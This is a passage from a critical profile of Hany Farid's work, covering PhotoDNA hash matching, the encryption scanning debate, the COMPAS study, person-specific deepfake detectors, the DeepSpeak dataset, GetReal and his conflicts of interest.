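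The false matches look less damning if Farid's figure refers to comparisons between two images. About 198,000 distinct pictures make some 19.6 billion pairs, so one false match is an error rate of roughly one in 20 billion comparisons, which is close to his figure. But a service compares every upload with a whole list of hashes. NCMEC now shares 12.1 million hashes, and at that error rate, about one innocent face photo in 1,600 would match something on a list that long.

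The true rate is probably lower, because celebrity portraits resemble one another more than ordinary uploads do and NCMEC's list also covers videos. A rate based on a single event is also very uncertain, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel couldn't test real CSAM because almost nobody may lawfully hold it. Still, their work shows that "one in 50 billion" is not a safe estimate of the chance that PhotoDNA will wrongly flag a given photo.

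Farid's main answer to the risk of error is human review. Some companies check matches themselves and others send them straight to NCMEC, but he says a person looks at every report before the police contact anyone. This helps protect people from wrongful arrest, but a company may still suspend their accounts in the meantime.

Someone who deliberately alters an image can also defeat robust hashes. PhotoDNA's main limit, however, which Farid accepted at the start, is that it finds only images that someone has already verified and put on the list. It can't recognize a new photograph of abuse or a new AI-generated one. NCMEC has categorized more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated CSAM since 2023. Farid points out, though, that collectors tend to hold thousands of pictures, so one known image can justify a warrant that uncovers new ones.

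### Adoption and effect

Microsoft licenses PhotoDNA free of charge. Facebook adopted it early, and Gmail, Twitter, Reddit and Discord have used it too. In 2023, the European Commission counted more than 150 organizations using it.

Farid testified that PhotoDNA accounted for more than 95% of the "nearly 18 million" reports that NCMEC received in 2018, which contained over 45 million files. NCMEC's total for that year is usually given as 18.4 million. The 95% figure rests on Farid's word and is harder to check, because NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* doesn't break down reports by detection tool.

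It is unlikely to hold today. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and 1.4 million of them, nearly 7%, concerned adults enticing children online, which a search for known images isn't designed to detect. Videos made up 26.3 million of the 61.8 million files, and PhotoDNA was built for still images. The yearly totals are also a poor measure of abuse. They fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, according to the advocacy group Fight the New Drug, partly because NCMEC began bundling reports of the same viral material.

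Better evidence that scanning matters comes from the European Union, where privacy rules barred services from voluntarily scanning messages from December 2020 until lawmakers passed a temporary exemption. Reports from EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The figure covers all scanning tools and counts reports rather than crimes, but it does show that most reports depended on companies scanning messages.

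Repeated images remain a large part of the problem PhotoDNA was meant to solve. Just over half of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025 were duplicates. Farid says the main aim was always to spare victims the knowledge that strangers are still passing around pictures of their abuse, not to put people in prison.

### Extremist video

In 2016 Farid and the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against extremist ideologies, introduced a version of PhotoDNA for terrorist propaganda, later named eGlyph. A video is a series of still images, so the simplest approach is to hash a sample of them. Checking one frame per second of a three-minute video shot at 30 frames a second reduces the number of frames from 5,400 to 180. The Counter Extremism Project used eGlyph in 2018 to search for extremist videos on YouTube.

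Extending PhotoDNA's method to extremist content was easier technically than legally, because "extremist" has no agreed legal definition. Every image in the first PhotoDNA database showed a child under 12 in an explicit sexual act, so it was illegal to possess, and three people had checked it. By contrast, the same footage of a killing may be propaganda on one account, news on another and evidence of a war crime in an archive, and its hash is identical in all three. Farid writes in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021) that reports of human rights violations should stay on the public record.

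Farid answers this kind of objection by starting with the clear cases. He told Congress that some material is hard to classify, but that large amounts are plainly illegal or against a service's rules. He gave beheading and bomb-making videos as examples of content that no argument could justify. This is a reasonable way to choose the first entries on a list, but it doesn't settle who should control the list afterward or how someone could challenge an entry.

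### The encryption dispute

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company carrying the message can't see any pictures in it, so it can't compute their hashes. In March 2019 Facebook announced plans to encrypt its messaging services this way, and Farid said most of NCMEC's reports came from those services. He criticized the plan in *Facebook's plan for end-to-end encryption sacrifices a lot of security* (2019), an op-ed for Fox News. In *Briefing* (2019), he and the children's rights group 5Rights asked companies to delay end-to-end encryption until they could show that children would be no less protected. Facebook's parent company, Meta, made end-to-end encryption the default in Messenger in December 2023.

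Farid doesn't want to ban encryption and proposed two ways to combine it with detection. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so a server could compute a picture's hash without decrypting the picture. Alternatively, the sender's phone could compute the hash before encrypting the message and send the hash with it. Farid told Congress that such a hash reveals nothing about the image. Researchers have since used neural networks to partly reconstruct images from PhotoDNA hashes, although Steinebach asks how much of the result comes from the hashes and how much from the training pictures.

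Apple came closest to trying the second approach. In 2021 it planned to have iPhones hash photos being uploaded to iCloud, using its own robust hash, and to review an account only after about 30 matches. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter against the plan. Columbia Journalism Review's *Apple's plan to scan images on users' phones sparks backlash* quotes the letter as calling it "a radical new tool for invasive surveillance". Apple withdrew the plan. Farid considered the threshold of 30 matches "preposterously high". He argued that if the chance of one false match is one in a billion, the chance of two on different images is one in a billion billion. This holds only if the errors are independent, but Steinebach found that photos from the same series tend to have similar hashes.

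The critics' best argument is about the list of hashes more than the error rate. A matching program works equally well with any list, so a government that can require phones to scan for CSAM could later add political material. Users couldn't tell, because they can't inspect the hashes or the pictures they were made from. For this reason, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel would object to scanning on people's devices even if the hashes were perfect.

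Farid answers that people have predicted such abuse for over ten years and it hasn't happened. PhotoDNA's record counts in his favor, but companies chose to run it, and they ran it on their own servers. A legal duty to scan every phone would give governments a power they didn't have in those years. His own work on extremist video also shows how easily the method can be extended to a new kind of content, though that is very different from censoring dissent.

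He also accuses the critics of hypocrisy, because nobody objects when WhatsApp checks links for malware on the user's own phone. The comparison shows that scanning on a device can coexist with encryption, but it leaves out that a malware filter warns the user, while a CSAM match may lead to the user being reported to the authorities.

Privacy advocates also object that scanning treats everyone as a suspect. Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compared the US Justice Department's demands to "putting a camera in every living room". Farid replied that the department wanted access only with a warrant, which can also authorize a search of a living room. This is a good answer to anyone who claims a right to absolute secrecy, but a weaker defense of PhotoDNA, because PhotoDNA checks everyone's pictures without a warrant and its matches often provide the grounds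 for obtaining one.

Lawmakers in Europe remain divided over scanning. The EU's exemption for voluntary scanning lapsed on April 3, 2026. Member states restored it in July but left out end-to-end encrypted apps, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Talks on a permanent law ended in late September without a deal on mass scanning, according to *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (2026) by Breyer, a campaigner against the proposal.

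### Regulation and free speech

Farid argues that technology companies are able to act but lack the will. Before PhotoDNA existed, he says, YouTube built a system to find copyrighted material because film and music companies were threatening to sue. Facebook and YouTube remove legal pornography because it would scare off advertisers. He thinks the companies resisted acting on CSAM because success would have left them no excuse for ignoring terrorism, drug sales and disinformation. They also make more money from advertising when people keep watching, whatever the content.

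The copyright example is his strongest evidence that legal pressure works, although automatic copyright filters have a reputation for removing lawful videos. His claim that the companies "did nothing" between 2003 and 2008 is too harsh, since Microsoft says it began working with police and child advocates in 2003. Techdirt's *Professor Wrongly Blames Apple For CSAM* accuses him of blaming service providers for the acts of people who make and upload the material.

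US law requires companies to report CSAM they become aware of, but using NCMEC's hash list is voluntary. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields companies from most lawsuits over what users post and what the companies remove. Farid says that Congress wrote it to encourage moderation and that companies now hide behind it. He doubts that fines are enough, since Facebook's share price rose after the Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion.

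Farid answers the objection that moderation violates free speech by saying that services already ban plenty of lawful speech under their own rules. This is true of a private company acting freely, but it doesn't cover removals that a government demands, which many free-speech critics fear most. Others argue that bad speech is best answered with more speech. Farid told Congress that sunshine may be the best disinfectant, "but for germs, not the plague". He replies that these critics assume a fair contest, while the services promote whatever is most outrageous.

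He has since extended the argument to AI. In February 2026, answering questions after a lecture on the day he received the McGuire Prize, he said society doesn't have to choose between innovation and safety, because medicine, travel and electronics have both, Dartmouth reported. He called for regulation, and for schools to teach digital literacy early. His examples show that regulated industries can innovate, but not which rules would suit AI or what those rules would cost.

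### The COMPAS study

Farid's best-known research on public decisions is his test, with Julia Dressel, of COMPAS, a program courts use to predict reoffending. For *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), they took the records of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and recruited 400 people online. Each person read short descriptions of 50 defendants, which gave their age, sex, current charge and criminal history but not their race, and predicted who would reoffend within two years.

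| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| One untrained person, on average | about 63% |
| Majority vote of 20 people | 67% |
| COMPAS | 65% |
| Formula using only age and number of past convictions | about 67% |

A little under half of the defendants reoffended, so predicting "no" every time would have been right slightly more than half the time. The errors COMPAS and the volunteers made also differed by race in similar ways. Among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS wrongly labeled about 40% of Black people and 25% of white people as likely to reoffend. The volunteers' figures were 37% and 27%, even though nobody had told them anyone's race. Criminal history alone can carry racial differences into a prediction.

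The company behind COMPAS objected that its risk score uses six inputs, not the 137 that Dressel and Farid had mentioned, which makes it less surprising that a two-factor formula could match it. Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem made a more serious criticism in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). The volunteers had learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges don't. Lin and colleagues reproduced the original result, but when they withheld this feedback or supplied richer information about each defendant, algorithms did better than people. The 2018 study therefore doesn't establish that people predict as well as software in a real courtroom. The criticism doesn't undermine its finding that a two-factor formula could match COMPAS, which gives a court good reason to ask what a proprietary program adds before paying for it.

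## Deepfake research at Berkeley, and GetReal

PhotoDNA is little help against deepfakes because someone with an image generator can immediately replace a blocked picture. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, Farid says they can "make 100 more in the next 30 seconds". He therefore returned to the question he had studied at Dartmouth, whether a recording is genuine. His first collaborator on this work at Berkeley was Shruti Agarwal.

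### Person-specific models

Deepfake videos of people talking came in three main kinds in 2019. A face swap puts one person's face on another's head, and a lip-sync fake changes only the mouth to match new audio. In a puppet-master fake, a performer in front of a camera controls the target's expressions and head. One early detector caught face swaps because the faces rarely blinked, but the next generation of software added blinking. Other detectors relied on traces in the pixels, which a forger can destroy by resizing or recompressing the video.

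In *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), Agarwal, Farid and colleagues used coarser evidence, namely how a person's face and head move together. Barack Obama tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns. A fake driven by a performer shows the performer's habits instead, and in a lip-sync fake the mouth no longer moves with the rest of the face. Their detector learns from genuine video of one person and flags video in which that person doesn't move as usual.

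Software first measures 20 things in every frame. Sixteen are facial movements, such as raising the inner brow or dimpling the cheek, and the other four are the head's nod and sideways tilt and the width and height of the mouth. For each ten-second clip, the program then calculates how closely every pair of measurements x and y rises and falls together:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

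Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the clip. The correlation r is 1 if the two always move in step, −1 if they move in opposite directions and 0 if there is no linear relation. With invented numbers for five moments, the calculation looks like this:

| | Five moments | Correlation with smile |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of smile | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | |
| Head tilt in degrees, genuine | −4, −1, 0, 1, 4 | 0.98 |
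| Head tilt in degrees, impersonator | 1, −2, 0, 2, −1 | 0 |

Twenty measurements make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, so each clip becomes a list of 190 correlations. A one-class support vector machine, a program that needs examples of only one category, draws a boundary around the lists from genuine clips, and any clip outside it is suspect. Agarwal and colleagues found that a program trained to tell Obama from random people, the more obvious choice, would have accepted nearly all lip-sync fakes of him, because the fakes are much closer to him than to strangers.

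They built models of Obama, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump and Elizabeth Warren. The usable footage ranged from 12.5 hours for Obama to 2.2 for Warren. They tested the models on clips of 1,004 other people, clips of comedians impersonating the five politicians, and face swaps made from the comedians' performances. They tested only Obama's model on lip-sync and puppet-master fakes.

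Griffin (2020), in *World leaders can rest easy for now after researchers find new ways*, put the method's accuracy at 92% or better. That single figure doesn't show how strict the boundary between genuine and fake clips was. A stricter boundary stops more fakes but also rejects more genuine clips, so Agarwal and colleagues measured how many genuine clips each model recognized while letting through 1%, 5% or 10% of the fakes.

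### The Zelenskyy model

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a deepfake appeared in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to surrender. It was crude, and Zelenskyy had warned people to expect it. In *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022), Matyáš Boháček, then at a secondary school in Prague, and Farid prepared for more convincing deepfakes.

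They added the positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists, which brought the number of measurements to 32 and the number of pairs to 496. The training video came from 506 minutes of footage of Zelenskyy in four settings, including a bunker and an armchair, because people move differently in a formal address than in an interview.

| Measurements used | Genuine Zelenskyy clips accepted | Clips of seven other public figures rejected | Lip-sync clips caught | Clips of the March 2022 fake caught |
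|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and head | 94.7% | 91.7% | 17.4% | 83.9% |
| Arms and hands | 95.0% | 77.4% | 12.1% | 33.3% |
| Both | 97.1% | 100% | 94.9% | 100% |

The combined model catches nearly all of the lip-sync clips, even though the two smaller models each miss more than four-fifths of them. This is probably because 240 of its 496 pairs link the face or head to the arms, and neither smaller model includes any of these. Zelenskyy's nods are closely correlated with his hand movements. A lip-sync program changes neither, but it can break the link between his hands and mouth.

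These results are based on only three minutes of fake video, two from three commissioned lip-sync fakes and one from the real deepfake. The 97.1% is also probably too high. Boháček and Farid cut the footage into 157,752 overlapping clips, about one for every fifth of a second, and divided them at random between training and testing. Many test clips must have been almost identical to clips used in training. Holding back whole speeches for testing would have been fairer.

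Another of their experiments suggests that the method is hard to cheat because an impersonator would have to get hundreds of small habits right at once. A model using only the 20 most telling pairs reached 63.4% accuracy on the other public figures and the fakes, against 99.88% for the full set. In a later article for the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Boháček and Farid added vocal mannerisms to the facial and gestural ones. The method requires hours of authentic video of each person it protects, which is practical for a president but not for most victims of fraud.

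### Current generators

General detectors, which look for signs of fakery in anyone's video, don't have that requirement, but they often fail on kinds of fakes they weren't trained on. Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019–20 drew 2,116 teams, and the winning entry correctly classified about 65% of a held-back set where guessing would have scored 50%. The best model from that contest caught 13.3% of the Zelenskyy lip-sync clips.

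Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) repeated the exercise with newer fakes in *The DeepSpeak Dataset*. Sarah Barrington, a Berkeley researcher, and her co-authors paid 500 people $7 each to record themselves reading, answering questions and performing simple actions. They used 14 video tools and three voice-cloning tools to make more than 50 hours of deepfakes from these recordings. Before swapping faces, they used software to pair people who looked alike, because a real fraudster would also pick a good match.

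All four video detectors they tested did reasonably well on fakes like those in their own training data but failed on DeepSpeak. After retraining, two versions of a detector called GenConViT reached an F1 score above 0.9 on DeepSpeak's fakes (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed fakes and false alarms), but their scores on the old fakes dropped below 0.2.

Even on familiar material, GenConViT correctly identified 98.2% of fakes but only 56.7% of genuine videos. If 10 videos in 1,000 were fake, a detector with those rates would flag nearly all 10, but also about 429 genuine ones, so its results would be of little use to a newspaper.

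DeepSpeak tested general detectors, and a person-specific model has different strengths. When a performer drives a deepfake, it carries the performer's habits, however realistic it looks. But a generator trained on hours of the target's speeches could reproduce the target's habits too, leaving the model little to detect. In 2022, Boháček and Farid thought faces and gestures together would be reliable "for at least a few years", partly because realistic hands were hard to synthesize. That has since become much easier. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio summarized an interview in which Farid said that deepfakes now evade tools he created, without naming the tools. The Zelenskyy figures are best read as historical results, not as estimates of how well the model would work now.

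Farid's group has also looked for cues that don't depend on one person's mannerisms. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (2025) describes a detector that looks for irregularities in facial biometrics, the measurements software uses to recognize a face, and tests it on DeepSpeak fakes.

### What people can see and hear

Farid also tested whether people need such tools. In 2022 he and the psychologist Sophie Nightingale published *AI-Synthesized Faces Are Indistinguishable from Real Faces and More Trustworthy*. They matched each of 400 faces made by Nvidia's StyleGAN2 generator with a photograph of a real person of similar age, sex, race and appearance. Each participant saw 128 of the 800 faces.

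| Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real or synthetic? | 315 | 48.2% correct |
| The same, after a short lesson and with feedback | 219 | 59.0% correct |
| How trustworthy, from 1 to 7? | 223 | Real 4.48, synthetic 4.82 |

Guessing would have scored 50%. The small difference in trust may arise because synthetic faces tend toward the average, and people find average faces more trustworthy. StyleGAN2 is now an old generator, so the results are weak evidence of exactly how well people spot fakes today, but newer fakes are unlikely to be easier to spot.

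Video gives viewers more cues. Boháček and Farid cite an experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues in which individuals spotted 66% of deepfake videos. Pooling everyone's answers raised accuracy to 80%, while showing individuals a detector's prediction raised theirs only to 73%.

In 2025, Barrington, Emily Cooper and Farid published *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*. In one task, listeners judged whether two recordings came from the same person, and they mistook a clone for the person it copied about 80% of the time. In another, they judged whether a single recording was real, and they identified clones as AI about 60% of the time.

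A frightened parent answering the phone at night would probably do worse, because nobody has told them to expect a fake, though they know their child's voice, which a stranger in an experiment does not. One lawyer who was working with Farid on a sensitive case was fooled at first despite knowing Farid's voice. He received a call about the case from Farid's number, in Farid's voice, and only later grew suspicious enough to call back. The two then agreed on a code word. Farid and his wife also have one for emergencies, and he recommends this "analog solution to a digital problem" to other families.

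### GetReal

Ballistic Ventures, a cybersecurity investment firm, began building GetReal in 2022 with Farid and Ted Schlein, one of the firm's partners. The company launched publicly in 2024 with $7 million in seed funding and raised another $17.5 million in March 2025. Matt Moynahan is chief executive, and Farid is chief science officer.

At first, GetReal only examined images, recordings and videos that customers sent, and reported what it could about whether they were authentic. Then, Farid told Scientific American, impostors began turning up on live Zoom and Teams calls. GetReal now also sells software that analyzes the sound and picture of Teams, Zoom and Webex calls as they happen. In May 2026 it released identity verification. Confirming that a video is genuine doesn't establish who is in it, since a job applicant, for example, may be a real person using someone else's name.

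Farid expects live calls to be easier to check than files. A forger can spend all day improving a file, but a fake on a call has to appear immediately. The detector can wait five seconds and collect about 150 frames at the usual 30 per second. His argument is plausible, but he gives less weight to the detector's own time limit, since software that interrupts a call also has to decide quickly. Video calls are also heavily compressed, which hides traces of manipulation.

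False alarms are the harder commercial problem. If a large company holds 10,000 calls a day and one includes an impostor, software that wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls will give staff about 100 false warnings for every real one. Farid compares this to car alarms, which everyone ignores. He says GetReal analyzes calls "with very high fidelity", but this is the company's own claim, and he gave no error rate. The DeepSpeak results are a good reason to ask for an independently measured error rate on generators the company hasn't trained on.

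As Farid describes it, GetReal's method is closer to his Dartmouth work than to a typical AI detector. The staff look for a specific trace that many generators leave and that survives resizing and recompression, then build a test for it. In court, this lets Farid show a jury the artifact he found. He doesn't want to testify that something is fake "because the computer told me so". The other side's expert can also check his reasoning, though a court can't know how much a trace proves until someone has measured the test's error rate.

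### The missile video from Minab

According to Alimardani and Rigot's *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026), US strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, on February 28, 2026. Iranian state media reported 165 to 180 dead, many of them students. President Trump suggested that the missile might have been someone else's. About a week later, Mehr, an Iranian news agency, released a few seconds of video that seemed to show an American cruise missile, and Farid examined whether the footage was real.

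Iran would benefit from a convincing fake, and the United States would benefit from casting doubt on a genuine video. Alimardani and Rigot worry about the second possibility. They argue that generative AI lets every side in a war replace documented facts with lasting doubt.

Farid began with physics, asking whether the scene was consistent with the real world, according to Kupferschmidt's profile as quoted by Longreads (2026). He had learned to ask this after a fake photograph showed John Kerry beside Jane Fonda at an anti-war protest. To answer the question, he often rebuilds a scene in three dimensions, as he did for the Oswald photograph. For a missile video, such a model can show whether the missile's path, the buildings and the smoke are consistent with a single camera position. AI-generated video may fail this test because a generator makes each frame look right without having to keep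 the scene consistent.

A video can pass all of these tests and still come from another town or another war, so other investigators checked the location. Daily Sabah's *Probe points at US for airstrike on Iranian school that killed 165* (2026) reports that Trevor Ball of Bellingcat, a group that investigates with public sources, matched the video to a site near the school, and that the Associated Press independently confirmed the location. Ball also identified the missile as a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in this war known to have Tomahawks.

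According to GBH's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026), the video shows the missile hitting another building in the school's walled compound, probably a clinic, while smoke is already rising from the part where the school stood. Because it doesn't show the school itself being hit, even a fully authenticated video is indirect evidence about the school. It puts an American missile in the compound shortly after the school was hit, which makes another country's involvement much less likely. Forensic analysis could support the footage, but the case against the United States also depended on the map and the weapon.

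People ask Farid to check videos every day, and many of the videos are fake. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, asked him and his former student Siwei Lyu about a clip of an explosion in a room full of monitors. Both found signs of AI. Lyu pointed to a doorframe that warped unnaturally.

### Detection and speed

In July 2026 Farid said that he no longer trusts his own eyes to verify an image or video, WBUR (2026) reported. He had already been finding since his Dartmouth years that people judge shadows and reflections badly, and his tools exist because looking isn't enough. Now even experts gain little from looking. He still uses measurement, and his remark doesn't mean that it has failed.

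Measurement takes time, however, and a video can spread on social media before the analysis is finished. The US Take It Down Act gives services 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones. Farid, who acknowledges that he worked on early versions of the bill, calls that window ridiculous because "everything happens in the first 90 seconds". An analysis that arrives the next day can still be useful to a court or a historian, but it does much less for people who have already seen and shared the video.

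His 2025 article in PNAS Nexus, *Mitigating the Harms of Manipulated Media*, addresses the wider problem of limiting the damage. In his interview with Scientific American, he says he would put pressure on the few dozen companies that host the tools for making abusive images, the app stores that offer them and the card companies that process the payments. This is consistent with his earlier argument for regulation, and it has a practical advantage over detection because a payment company doesn't have to decide whether each picture is fake. It would do little about political fakes made with ordinary, legal software.

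Farid also estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). This estimate has much weaker support than his experimental results. Testing it would require a sample of popular posts and a rule for what counts as fake, because a retouched portrait, a real video with a false caption and a cartoon made with AI could each be classified as fake or not. Without those, the number is an expert's impression rather than a measurement.

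### Commercial interests

Farid has a financial interest in some of these questions. He co-founded and works for GetReal, which sells protection against the fakes he warns about. He is also a paid adviser to the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes records of a picture's origin and edits. His warnings that people can't trust their eyes make both the protection and the records easier to sell.

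Organizations with a stake in his university research have also funded it. *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior* (2020) lists Facebook and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, among the supporters of his group. Facebook's money didn't visibly soften his criticism of the company, since he was publicly attacking its encryption plans at about the same time.

The conflict matters most where a claim depends on his word alone, as with GetReal's accuracy or the share of fake content online. It matters less for the experiments on faces and voices, which other researchers can repeat. DeepSpeak falls in between. It shows academic detectors failing, and Farid co-founded a company that sells a detector, but the authors released their code and made the recordings available to other researchers. Some of his advice also runs against his commercial interest, such as using a family code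 word, which is free.

Farid speaks openly about GetReal in interviews, but readers don't always learn of the connection. Maiberg (2026) introduces him as GetReal's co-founder in *The Future of Deepfakes and the Decline of Reality (With Hany Farid)*, and Full Fact gives his title at the company. In an item about how hard deepfakes have become to spot, WBUR's written introduction calls him only a Dartmouth professor.
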